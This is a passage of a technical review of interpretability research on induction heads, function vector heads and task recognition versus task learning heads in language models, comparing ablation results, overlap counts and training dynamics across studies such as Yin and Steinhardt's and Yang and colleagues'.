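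### Whether shared heads explain the earlier results

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from heads with both functions. In their larger models, protecting the top FV heads removed the extra harm from induction ablation. But Crosbie and Shutova did not compute FV scores for their models, and Yin and Steinhardt did not run those models or the pattern tasks, so neither study tests this explanation on the results in the table.

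The explanation is hardest to apply to the 1% ablations. If Llama-3-8B resembles the large models in Yin and Steinhardt's study, the ten heads with the highest induction scores probably include at most two of the top 20 FV heads. Those one or two heads would have to account for most of the 31.6-percentage-point fall on the repetition task. This is possible, but ablation with exclusion has not shown it. If a model's two top 2% sets share no heads, removing up to 2% of its heads gives the same result with or without exclusion. The method can therefore show the influence of shared heads only in larger ablations or in models whose top sets overlap.

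Differences between the tasks may explain more. The letter tasks require a model to notice repeated tokens, which is close to what induction heads do on random text, and the labels "Foo" and "Bar" are already in the prompt. But many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require an answer that is not in the prompt. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports similar results on pattern tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing one top induction head had little effect, but removing more than three effectively stopped the model from detecting the patterns.

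Repeated input tokens cannot be the whole reason, though. In the two-label word-pair tasks, Crosbie and Shutova made sure that no example shared a word with the query in the same category, yet removing 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B still lowered performance by about 30 points. The labels repeat in these tasks, so copying could still be part of the reason.

Crosbie and Shutova's random ablations removed the same number of heads from each layer as the induction ablation. They caused much smaller losses, so disturbing those layers was not enough to cause the harm. This does not show whether the induction heads mattered because of their induction behavior or because some were also FV heads. If FV heads made up 2% of the heads in those layers, 31 random heads would include fewer than one FV head on average.

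Yin and Steinhardt also ran a control that removed random heads from one chosen layer at a time, drawing from other layers only after removing every head in the chosen one. In Llama 2, with 32 heads per layer, a 20% ablation would take 32 heads from the chosen layer and 173 from elsewhere, so this control does not match the layers of the induction or FV heads either. Separating the two functions would require comparing heads from the same layers with similar FV scores but different induction scores.

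Crosbie and Shutova came closer to testing the induction function by leaving the heads in place and blocking their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Doing this to the top 1% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B reduced accuracy on the repetition task to 65.3%, compared with 59.7% when they removed the heads. But at the final colon of a prompt, the blocked tokens include the labels that followed earlier colons. Todd and colleagues' FV heads attend most strongly to these example outputs, so the same intervention would probably disable an FV head too.

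### What the 2% line leaves in place

The exclusion rule exempts from removal only the heads in the top 2% on the other score. In a model with 1,024 heads, a head ranked 21st for induction therefore counts as a non-induction head when Yin and Steinhardt remove FV heads. They describe the removed FV heads as having a single function and no significant induction score, but the rule does not guarantee this. FV heads generally rank high for induction, so some of the harm from removing them could come from losing induction behavior.

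The same leniency makes the result for induction heads more convincing in one respect, because the removed heads can include some that rank just below the top 2% for FV, yet removing them does no more harm than removing random heads. But the 20 protected FV heads may perform some induction, so the experiment shows that a large model can do without most of its top induction heads if it keeps its top FV heads, not that few-shot learning works without induction. Protecting the top 10% on the other score would separate the functions more cleanly, but it would exclude about half of the FV heads from the FV ablation.

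Leaving even a few capable heads in place could affect the results of a removal experiment. The preprint *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that in Pythia 410M, removing six selected heads reduced accuracy on an induction test by 43%, while removing all eleven heads that responded strongly to induction reduced it to zero. The intact model scored only 3.7% on this test, so these reductions are from a low baseline. One head that mainly attended to the first token of the text also performed induction, and removing it alone cut induction by half.

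### Compensation by other heads

Removing some heads may also change what the remaining heads do. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a preprint, gives an example from the smallest GPT-2, which had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. One backup head normally added 0.07 to the model's preference for the correct name, but it added 0.21 after the heads that usually supply the name were removed.

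The effect can be larger across a whole model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tests GPT-2 XL, one of Yin and Steinhardt's twelve models. After removing the ten top retrieval heads, which fetch an answer from earlier text, it measures 0.97 logits of repair (a logit is a model's raw score for a token). That is about a fifth of the intact model's preference for the right answer. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 logits by contributing more, and heads that normally suppress the answer supplied 0.32 by suppressing it less.

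*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent self-repair comes from heads that already suppress the answer in the intact model. Their suppression depends on the heads that support the answer, so it changes when an experimenter removes those supporting heads. Weaker suppression therefore does not mean that another head has taken over the lost function.

None of these experiments measured compensation during Yin and Steinhardt's ablations. Compensation could explain their few-shot results only if other components replaced induction heads more successfully than they replaced FV heads. The FV heads left intact could make up for some of the loss of induction heads, as could heads that copy whole words, which a test on random tokens may miss. But removing induction heads still reduced the token-loss difference in the larger models, so any compensation there was incomplete.

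## Sorting heads by task recognition and task learning

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) classify heads by how their outputs change the model's scores for the possible answers. This shows what the heads contribute to the model's answers, while removing heads shows only how much the model depends on them. They released the paper in September 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026.

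The two categories come from *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which splits few-shot learning into task recognition and task learning. If a prompt labels film reviews "positive" or "negative", task recognition means working out that the answer should be one of those two words, and task learning means working out which reviews go with which word. A model that could only recognize the task would guess between the labels and be right about half the time. Task recognition heads move the prediction toward the set of labels, and task learning heads favor the right label within that set.

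### Scoring a head by its effect on the labels

A model has an unembedding vector for every token in its vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the residual stream after the last layer, at the last token of the prompt. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so the dot product of a head's output $a$ with the unembedding $w_y$ is the amount the head directly adds to the logit of label $y$ (ignoring the model's final normalization step).

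Yang and colleagues run the model on a prompt with eight examples and save each head's output at the last token. They then project the output onto the subspace spanned by the labels' unembeddings, which keeps only the part of $a$ that is a combination of those vectors. The task recognition score is the length of this projection:

$$R(a) = \lVert P_Y\, a \rVert$$

Here $Y$ is the set of labels and $P_Y$ is the projection. The task learning score is the average gap that the head opens between the right label $y^*$ and each wrong label, divided by the recognition score:

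$$L(a) = \frac{\frac{1}{|Y|-1}\sum_{y' \neq y^*} a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert P_Y\, a \rVert}$$

They sum each score over 50 prompts per dataset and rank the heads. An invented example with three-dimensional vectors shows how the scores separate two heads. Suppose the unembedding of "positive" is (0.5, 1, 0), that of "negative" is (−0.5, 1, 0), and "positive" is the right answer. The projection then keeps the first two numbers of a head's output and drops the third.

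| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | (0.7, 2.4, 1) | (0.8, 0.6, 1) |
| Added to the logit of "positive" | 2.75 | 1.0 |
| Added to the logit of "negative" | 2.05 | 0.2 |
| Task recognition score | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Task learning score | 0.28 | 0.8 |

Head A raises the logits of both labels a lot but barely separates them, so it ranks above head B for task recognition and below it for task learning. Direct logit attribution, an older method, would rank A higher for task learning because A adds more to the right label's logit. When Yang and colleagues tried that method on Llama3-8B, the heads it identified as task learning heads were largely task recognition heads.

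Projecting onto a subspace should also make the recognition score depend less on the exact label words, because related words such as "positive" and "favourable" have similar unembeddings. In five of six models, removing recognition heads found with the labels "positive" and "negative" hurt performance on prompts that used "favourable" and "unfavourable" more than removing heads found by the older method did.

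The task learning score doesn't depend on the size of a head's output. If head B's output shrank to a tenth of its size, its score would still be 0.8, although it would add only 0.08 to the gap between the labels. A head with almost no influence can therefore rank as a top task learning head. The task recognition score, in contrast, grows with the size of the output. Yang and colleagues prove that a head's output probably fits the label subspace better than other, randomly oriented subspaces if the projection makes up enough of the output's total length. But they rank heads by the projection's absolute length, so a large output can score well even if only a small part of it concerns the labels. A length also has no sign, so a head that lowers every label's logit scores as high as one that raises them.

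### Induction heads and the label set

The study covers Llama3-8B, Llama3.1-8B, Llama3.2-3B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B, the last two at reduced numerical precision. The main results are for Llama3-8B. All seven main datasets are classification tasks with two to six labels. They include film reviews (SST-2 and MR), questions sorted by type (TREC), and pairs of sentences where the model judges whether one follows from the other.

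Yang and colleagues also identify induction heads differently from Yin and Steinhardt. They score each head by how strongly it attends from the colon at the end of the prompt to the labels of the eight examples, and they do not use repeated random tokens. Heads that attend to example outputs but not to repeated random tokens, like several of Todd and colleagues' GPT-J heads, could therefore count as induction heads by this score but fail the usual test.

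The overlap measure is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two random sets, each containing 3% of the heads, have an expected coefficient of about 0.015. Averaged over the datasets, the top 3% of induction heads overlap with the top 3% of recognition heads well above that level, and much more than with the learning heads. The top 10% of induction heads also rank higher for task recognition, at about the top 20% on average, than for task learning, at about the top 50%. Randomly chosen heads would also average 50%, so by this measure induction heads are no better than other heads at picking the right label.

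Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads mainly help the model recognize the label set. They also call induction heads a subset of the recognition heads, but the ranks do not support that. If the top 10% of induction heads were all among the top 10% of recognition heads, their average recognition rank would be near 5%, not 20%.

The two scores also make some overlap likely from the start. A head that attends to the example labels and copies them writes label words into the residual stream, which gives it a high recognition score. Yang and colleagues confirm that top recognition heads attend to the example labels much more than learning heads, which attend mostly to the query. The result is better evidence about what label-attending heads do than about heads that continue random sequences.

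### What removing each group does to the answers

To separate the two functions, Yang and colleagues measured how often the model answered with any label from the prompt, right or wrong. In Llama3-8B, removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut this rate from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell with it. Removing the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but this rate by only about 10%, so the model still usually gave one of the labels but chose the wrong one more often.

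Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads. However, the experiment did not exclude heads that belong to both groups, so those heads could account for most of the damage.

The type of damage may also depend on which induction score selects the heads. Removing the 3% of heads with the highest random-token scores brought Llama-3-8B close to chance on Crosbie and Shutova's two-label repetition task. If the model was free to answer with any word, this result means it still produced the two labels but had lost the rule for choosing between them, which is a failure of task learning.

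Changes to the prompts give further evidence that the two functions are separate. Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no mapping to learn. Removing learning heads then had little effect, while removing recognition heads still had a clear one. When they swapped the labels so that positive reviews were labeled "negative", removing learning heads raised accuracy, as one would expect if those heads had been learning the swapped mapping.

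In a third change, Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with digits. Removing the recognition heads then had little effect, which they attribute to the new label set. But they also describe recognition heads as general across tasks. In the Llama models, removing recognition heads found on SST-2 brought accuracy close to zero on two datasets whose labels are "true", "false" and, in one case, "maybe". It isn't clear why the same heads should matter for "true" and "false" but not for 0 and 1. Perhaps other heads handle digits, which would make the recognition heads less general than the paper suggests.

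### The "strong" overlap with function vector heads

Yang and colleagues say their result echoes that of Yin and Steinhardt, whom they describe as finding that induction heads "overlap strongly" with function vector heads. But Yin and Steinhardt reported "low or zero overlap" between the two groups, along with a correlation between heads' induction and function vector scores.

Yang and colleagues define function vector heads in a footnote as the heads whose ablation most affects the right label's logit. Yin and Steinhardt instead select them by FV score, which involves no ablation.

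The most charitable reading of "overlap strongly" is that each group ranks high on the other's score, which Yin and Steinhardt found. The phrase could also refer to the larger sets in their ablations, which share more heads. It is wrong if it means that the two top 2% sets share many heads.

The different cutoffs explain little of the gap between the two studies' overlaps. In a model with 1,024 heads, moving from the top 2% to the top 3% adds about ten heads to each set and raises the expected Jaccard coefficient for random sets from 0.010 to 0.015. The 5–15% overlaps in Yin and Steinhardt's study correspond to Jaccard coefficients of about 0.03 to 0.08. The bigger difference is that Yang and colleagues never computed FV scores. The strong overlap they found is between label-attending heads and recognition heads, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Yin and Steinhardt's count.

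Recognition heads may still be a reasonable stand-in for function vector heads on classification tasks. A function vector head's output is averaged over prompts with different answers. If half the reviews in those prompts are positive and half are negative, the average cannot directly favor the right label for a particular review. It can make both labels more likely, which is task recognition, or give later layers information about the task.

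Yang and colleagues also built function vectors from the top recognition heads and added them halfway through the model on prompts with no examples. In Llama3-8B, this raised accuracy to the few-shot level, while vectors from learning heads raised it much less. In the two Qwen models, both kinds worked about equally well. Vectors from learning heads worked better in Llama3-8B when the task was to write film reviews with a given sentiment, which has no short list of possible answers. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's 37 tasks, such as translation, also lack a short list of labels, so treating FV heads as recognition heads is riskier for those tasks.

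### The dispute over depth

Yang and colleagues plot the top 10% of each group by layer on SST-2 and find recognition heads much deeper than induction heads. They present this as a partial challenge to Yin and Steinhardt, who describe FV heads as only "slightly deeper" than induction heads. The gap also appears in averages over all seven datasets. The table gives the average layer of each group, and its last two columns give the distance in layers between induction heads and recognition heads.

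| Model | Learning heads, top 3% | Induction heads, top 3% | Recognition heads, top 3% | Gap at top 3% | Gap at top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 16.9 | 16.7 | 26.2 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 16.9 | 16.7 | 26.1 | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 14.5 | 15.7 | 23.0 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 19.1 | 18.6 | 24.9 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.3 | 44.1 | 56.8 | 12.7 | 6.3 |
| Yi-34B | 36.6 | 38.2 | 47.2 | 9.1 | 7.0 |

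In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, the gap at the top 3% is almost a third of the model's depth. The reported p-values for the difference between the two groups are all below $10^{-25}$. Two sets of about 30 heads could not produce values that small, so the tests must pool heads from the seven datasets. Heads often recur across datasets, which makes the p-values far too low, but a difference of this size in all six models is unlikely to be due to chance.

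Using the top 10% instead of the top 2% cannot explain the disagreement, because the gap grows as the cutoff gets stricter and would probably be larger still at the top 2%. The table gives another reason to doubt that induction heads are a subset of recognition heads. Heads in both sets count equally toward both averages, so the whole gap comes from heads that the sets do not share.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from how the scores are defined. The recognition score counts only what a head writes directly in the direction of the label words, so a middle-layer head that passes task information to later layers could score close to zero. The FV score would count that head because it measures the effect on the final answer by any route. Function vectors also work poorly when added in late layers, which suggests that they depend on the layers after them to turn the task into an answer.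 Using absolute length may also favor deep heads if outputs get larger toward the end of the model.

Recognition heads sit deeper than learning heads, although a model would seem to need to recognize a task before learning it. Yang and colleagues answer that their categories describe changes to the logits, not stages of reasoning. When they compared the residual stream with the unembeddings layer by layer, it matched the right label better than the wrong ones within a few layers, but matched the labels better than unrelated words only much later. The second comparison is harder, though, because the best label has to beat every unrelated word in the vocabulary, while in the first the right label competes with at most five others. The labels would therefore tend to pass unrelated words later even if the model built up both kinds of information at the same rate.

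The effect of the tasks is harder to judge. Yin and Steinhardt's task list also includes SST-2, but they average FV scores over many tasks and do not report the depth of FV heads for SST-2 alone. The models differ as well. Their closest model to Llama3-8B, Llama 2 7B, has the same number of layers and heads, and its FV heads are no deeper than its induction heads. Computing FV scores and recognition scores for the same heads on SST-2 would show how much of the gap comes from the difference between the two scores.

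## Different roles within the function vector heads

Counting the heads that two groups share makes most sense if the heads in each group do the same job. The FV score is a single average, so heads with similar scores could play different roles, and heads that carry task information could score low. Several papers from 2026 select task-related heads in other ways and mostly find different heads.

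### Writers and cancellers

In the June 2026 preprint *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang studies three Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt has four examples and a query. Each example is a pair of digits from 0 to 7, labeled A or B according to a hidden rule. In the "hierarchical" family, the rule checks whether the first digit is above 3, the second digit is above 3, the digits add up to more than 7, or the digits are equal. In the "modular" family, it checks whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

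Wang finds candidate heads with direct logit attribution, which measures how much a head's output directly raises the right label's logit relative to the wrong one's. He then shuffles the example labels and subtracts the average contribution on the shuffled prompts, which leaves the part that depends on the labels. A head becomes a candidate if this part is statistically significant, or if its unadjusted contribution is among the 20 to 27 largest, positive or negative. Each final list has 20 to 30 heads, so most of them would have qualified on the size of their unadjusted contribution alone.

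Next, Wang gives each candidate a sign, using pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules. Let $R$ be the log probability of the label that is right under the first rule, minus that of the other label. For each pair, he computes

$$\frac{R_{\text{direct}} - R_{\text{corr}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{corr}}}$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ comes from the prompt with the first rule and $R_{\text{corr}}$ from the prompt with the other rule. $R_{\text{direct}}$ comes from the second prompt after an intervention on the head's direct contribution to the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $R$ is 1.2 on the first prompt and −0.8 on the second. If the intervention on one head moves the second value to −0.5, that head's ratio is 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15. If the value falls to −1.0 for another head, its ratio is −0.10.

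Wang averages the ratio over pairs where changing the rule moves $R$ by more than 0.5 nats, which keeps about half of the 200 pairs. Heads that pass a significance test and average at least 0.05 are "writers", and those at −0.05 or below are "cancellers". Across the three models and two rule families, he finds 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it has a role in both families.

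### What happens without the cancellers

Wang then removed each group by zero ablation and tested the models on 500 new prompts per setting. The last three columns of the table give the average change in $R$, in nats.

| Model and rule family | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without cancellers | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, hierarchical | 54.6% | 61.4% | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
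| Pythia 1B, hierarchical | 57.6% | 60.0% | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| Pythia 1.4B, hierarchical | 60.8% | 65.4% | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| Pythia 410M, modular | 55.6% | 59.0% | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| Pythia 1B, modular | 54.6% | 58.2% | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |
| Pythia 1.4B, modular | 56.2% | 59.8% | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 |

Removing the cancellers improves accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the first row, the two groups almost exactly offset each other, so an experimenter who removed all 14 heads at once would see no change in $R$ and might conclude that none of them mattered. But the balance depends on the type of ablation. When Wang replaced the outputs of both groups with their averages instead of zeros, $R$ fell by 0.17 nats.

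The accuracy gains are hard to interpret because the models can barely do the tasks. Most of the rules are false more often than true. If the digit pairs and rules are all equally common, a model that always gave the label for "false" would be right 61% of the time on the hierarchical tasks and 71% on the modular ones, and no intact model does better. Removing heads could therefore raise accuracy by making a model give the more common label more often. Mean ablation gives some reason to suspect this, because replacing the writers' outputs with their averages also raised accuracy on the modular tasks in all three models, even though writers are supposed to support the right answer.

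The paired test is less open to this objection because a head that favors the same label under both rules gets a ratio of about zero. The evidence that some heads push toward the correct label and others push away from it is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model would perform better without the second group.

It is also unclear whether the cancellers are FV heads. The FV score is signed, so a head that lowers the probability of the right answer on most tasks ranks near the bottom, not in the top 2%. Wang calls the heads "candidate" FV heads and leaves their overlap with the standard selection to future work, so the experiments don't fully support the paper's title.

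Like the task recognition score, direct logit attribution could miss FV heads that work through later layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), a preprint on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, finds that function vectors can make a model give the right answer over 90% of the time and still decode into incoherent words. Nadaf builds the vectors from the whole residual stream, so this is only indirect evidence about individual heads.

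### Heads that change sides between tasks

Wang also tested the groups from Pythia 410M on prompts that ask for antonyms or capital cities. Removing the six cancellers found on the hierarchical tasks lowered the correct antonym's logit by 1.56, so the group supported the answer on that task. On capitals, removing either family's cancellers raised the correct answer's logit, by 0.14 in one case and 0.23 in the other.

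One head in layer 11 is a canceller in both rule families. Removing it lowered the right antonym's logit by 0.069 and had almost no effect on capitals. These measurements cover only the right answer's logit, so they would also include a drop that affected every word equally and left the model's answer unchanged. Still, "canceller" seems to describe what a head does on a particular task, and the same head could help on another.

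In all six settings, writers place 34–52% of their attention at the end of the prompt on the example labels. For cancellers, the share is 9 to 17 percentage points lower. Induction heads often attend to example labels too, so writers may be more likely than cancellers to have high induction scores. Only a test on repeated random tokens could establish that.

### Heads that represent a concept in any format

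In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) ask whether the heads that cause a model to perform a task are also the ones that represent it most abstractly. They use 1,050 prompts covering seven concepts, such as antonym and past tense. Each concept has 50 prompts in each of three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English.

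For each head, they compute the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. The head's score is the rank correlation between these similarities and a table with 1 for pairs that share a concept and 0 for all other pairs. A head scores high if its output for an English antonym prompt is closer to its output for a multiple-choice antonym prompt than to its output for an English past-tense prompt. The sum of the top heads' outputs is a concept vector. They select FV heads with the usual patching method, averaged over all the concepts and formats.

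The table shows how many heads appear in the top 20 of both rankings and how many appear in the top 100 of both. The numbers in parentheses are the average overlaps for two random sets, calculated from the head counts alone.

| Model | Heads | Shared in the top 20 | Shared in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 (0.4) | 28 (9.8) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 (0.1) | 6 (2.0) |
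| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 4 (0.5) | 39 (12.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 (0.1) | 13 (2.0) |

The overlap in the top 20 is close to zero in three of the four models, and Opiełka and colleagues describe the two sets as largely distinct. But the top 20 is about 2% of the heads in the small models and only 0.4% in the two large ones. If the cutoff is about 2% in every model, which means the top 100 in the large ones, the overlap is 5–20%. This is similar to the 5–15% overlap that Yin and Steinhardt found between induction heads and FV heads in the models that had any. In the top 100, the two rankings share about three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance.

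FV heads and concept heads are in similar layers but have different effects. In Llama 3.1 70B, Opiełka and colleagues patched head outputs from prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another. In all six combinations of formats, the five heads with the largest effects included at least one of the original top five FV heads and none of the top five concept heads.

Another test used prompts that mix antonym examples with translations into French. For the query "salty", the FV from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the FV from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from, but had very little effect on prompts with no examples. Concept heads seem able to strengthen a task that the prompt already contains,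 while FV heads can introduce one but also carry information about the prompt's format.

The set of FV heads depends on the prompt format. In Llama 3.1 70B, three heads rank in the top ten for all three formats, while six rank in the top ten only for multiple choice. An overlap count from one format may therefore not hold for another.

### Two more ways to select task heads

Other selection methods also find heads that carry task information but overlap little with the FV heads. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) decode each head's output into words and look for words that describe the task. For example, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces "cities" when the prompt asks for a capital, whether through examples or a written instruction. On average, 73% of these "lexical task heads" are the same for both kinds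 of prompt. They are largely separate from the model's top 20 FV heads, but patching their average outputs into prompts without a task raises accuracy.

Davidson and colleagues reported in 2025 that function vectors from written instructions come from mostly different heads than function vectors from examples. A complete list of the function vector heads found with few-shot prompts would therefore leave out many heads that represent tasks given as written instructions.

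*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, preprint, September 2026) estimates what each head would normally write after a given token, based on its average attention in ordinary text. It then selects the ten heads whose average output on a task's prompts differs most from that estimate. In GPT-J, four to seven of these are among the ten heads with the highest FV scores for the task. In Gemma-2-2B, only two or three are, and the selected heads are in layers 6–9, while the FV heads are in layers 12–15.

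Neither set in Gemma-2-2B is consistently better for building function vectors. Adler and colleagues summed each set's average outputs and added the result to prompts with no examples. For past tenses, accuracy was 47% with the FV heads and 96% with the other set; for capitals, it was 91% and 1%. Heads outside the top FV scorers can therefore also supply a usable task representation, and for some tasks they supply a better one.

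In the smallest GPT-2, a vector built from the differences made the model name a capital on all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. The vector carried the category of the answer but too little information to pick the answer. FV heads in a model this small may therefore do a simpler job than those in GPT-J, although Yin and Steinhardt's overlap count includes both small and large models.

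### How examples contribute to a function vector

The standard function vector is an average over many prompts, so it doesn't show what the heads do on any one of them. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead sum the FV heads' outputs on a single prompt, mostly in Gemma-2-2B. They select the heads separately for each model and task.

To isolate one example's contribution, they block the last token's attention to the other examples and sum the FV heads' outputs again. They then approximate the full vector as a weighted sum of these single-example vectors, using the same weights for a whole batch of prompts. The approximation is close (average cosine similarity of at least 0.925), and adding it to prompts with no examples recovers most of the full vector's effect on accuracy.

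The weights relate to where the FV heads attend. On ordinary tasks, the heads mostly favor recent examples. To test whether content also matters, Wang and colleagues included ambiguous examples that fit more than one task. For instance, "cut → cut" could mean "give the past tense" or "copy the word", while "go → went" is clear. The FV heads attended more to the clear examples. In one past-tense test with ten examples, three of them clear, the clear ones received 32% of the heads' attention to examples when the model could not compare the examples with each other, and 61% when it could.

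An induction score cannot detect this preference, because the random-token test contains no clear or ambiguous examples. These prompts end in a tab, and a tab also precedes every example's answer, so matching repeated tokens would not by itself lead a head to attend more to the answer in a clear example. An FV head that does so could still score high for induction. But the attention figures are averages over a task's FV heads, so a few selective heads could produce the preference while the rest only favor recent examples.

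### Consequences for the overlap count

Wang's results suggest that averaging FV scores over tasks could hide heads that matter for many tasks, as well as specialized heads. For example, a hypothetical head might raise the probability of the right answer by 0.06 on 18 of Yin and Steinhardt's 37 tasks, lower it by 0.06 on another 18, and have no effect on the last. Its FV score would be zero, so it would rank below a head that raises the probability by 0.01 on every task.

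Leaving out heads whose effect changes sign between tasks could bias the overlap in either direction. The overlap would look too small if these heads tend to have high induction scores, because the count would miss heads that belong to both groups, and too large if they tend to have low scores. None of these papers reports induction scores for these heads.

Opposing effects could also complicate Yin and Steinhardt's ablation with exclusion, where removing induction heads from the larger models did little harm to few-shot accuracy. If some of the removed heads supported the right answers and others suppressed them, these effects could partly cancel, and the heads would look unimportant as a group even though some mattered individually.

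Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect would include the suppressing heads but mix the two roles. When Wang ranked heads by the absolute effect of removing them, the top 20 on the hierarchical tasks included 9 of the 14 cancellers and only 1 of the 27 writers. On the modular tasks, the top 20 included 16 of the 27 writers and only 1 of the 13 cancellers.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) selects FV heads separately for each task rather than averaging over tasks. Doing the same with Yin and Steinhardt's data would give 37 overlap counts per model instead of one, and would show whether induction heads are more common among the FV heads for extractive tasks than for abstractive ones. However, each ranking would use only 100 prompts, so the selection of heads near the cutoff would be less certain than with the average.

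## How individual heads change over training in the Pythia models

The overlap counts and most of the ablations use fully trained models. A head that ends training as an FV head could have been an induction head earlier, so the two groups might be closely related even if they share few members at the end. To look for such changes, Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints each (copies of the model saved during training). Training changes a head's weights but not its place in the network, so one can follow each head across checkpoints.

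### When each kind of head appears

At each checkpoint, Yin and Steinhardt averaged the induction scores of the top 2% induction heads and the FV scores of the top 2% FV heads, and measured few-shot accuracy. All seven models showed a similar pattern. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads around step 16,000. Induction scores jumped and then leveled off or fell slightly, while FV scores climbed slowly until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy started to rise around when the induction heads appeared and kept rising.

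According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, or about 2.1 million per step. Induction heads therefore appear after roughly 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training, and FV heads after roughly 34 billion, or 11%. The induction head figure is close to the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues reported for other models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that several other kinds of head also emerge at similar points in models of different sizes.

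Kapl and colleagues found the same order in their 3-billion-parameter models, which they trained on different text, so the order is not unique to Pythia. They trained each model only once. Their regular checkpoints are 2,000 steps (about 4.7 billion tokens) apart, which they note is too far apart to show when induction heads first start to form.

Yin and Steinhardt take the delay to mean that induction is a simple mechanism that models can learn early, while the FV mechanism is more complex and needs longer training. In their summary of findings, they label the claim about complexity as speculation.

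### Heads that start with high induction scores

Yin and Steinhardt also plotted both scores over training for individual heads in the top 2% sets. In many of the heads that end up with high FV scores, the induction score jumps early in training, at about the same time as in the dedicated induction heads, and reaches a similar level, while the FV score is still low. Later, the FV score climbs and the induction score gradually declines.

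The paper gives no count or percentage of these heads, describing them as "many" in some places and "some" in others. Going by the number of heads in each model, the final FV sets of the seven Pythia models together contain 63 heads, so "many" can mean a few dozen at most. Twenty of the 63 are in Pythia 2.8B, where the function vector did not work, and only one is in the 70-million-parameter model.

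Yin and Steinhardt add that heads change only from induction to FV, but one of their two descriptions of this contradicts their main finding if taken literally. They write that no induction heads developed significant FV ability and that these heads' FV scores stayed low throughout training. But a head that changes from induction to FV is an induction head that develops FV ability, so the statement makes sense only for heads that still rank as induction heads at the end of training.

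Even then, at least one Pythia model must have a head that finishes training with high scores on both tests. Five of the twelve models in the overlap count have heads in both top 2% sets. At most four of those five can be non-Pythia models, because the twelve include only five non-Pythia models and one of them, the smallest GPT-2, has no shared heads.

In another passage, they write that they never saw an induction head that started with a high FV score. This is the true reverse of the main finding and the version that matters for their interpretation.

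### Two conjectures

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations, which they call working conjectures. One, the precursor conjecture, is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. On this view, the model first learns induction as a simple way to use its context, then builds on it to develop the more sophisticated FV mechanism, which gradually replaces induction because it works better on few-shot tasks.

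Their main evidence for this conjecture is that some heads start with high induction scores and end as FV heads. They interpret the decline in induction scores as a sign that these heads stop performing induction once they have learned a more effective mechanism, and they note that no head makes the opposite change. FV heads also appear later in training and sit somewhat deeper in the network, which would make sense if FV heads perform a more complex computation. Few-shot accuracy starts to rise when induction heads appear and continues to improve as FV scores climb, so induction might account for the first gains and the FV mechanism for later ones. Removing induction heads with low FV scores from finished models lowers few-shot accuracy only slightly, which suggests that induction matters less once FV heads exist.

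Some FV heads have low induction scores throughout training, so the precursor conjecture does not fully explain where FV heads come from.

According to the combination conjecture, FV heads combine induction with another mechanism. On this view, the heads that seem to change from induction heads to FV heads perform both functions, and perhaps others. Their induction scores fall because their attention patterns become more varied, but they still perform induction. The two kinds of head would then share part of their mechanism, which would explain why induction and FV scores are correlated in fully trained models.

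Yin and Steinhardt consider their ablation results a significant problem for this explanation. If FV heads depended on a combination of induction and something else, FV heads without significant induction scores should matter less, but removing them clearly reduces few-shot accuracy. However, the FV heads they removed could still have had fairly high induction scores, which weakens the objection.

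The precursor conjecture also doesn't fit the finished models well. If FV heads had stopped performing induction, we would expect their final induction scores to be ordinary, but in most models they still rank high. The heads may have lost most of their induction behavior and still outrank heads that never had any, but the ranking fits a partial loss at least as well as a complete one.

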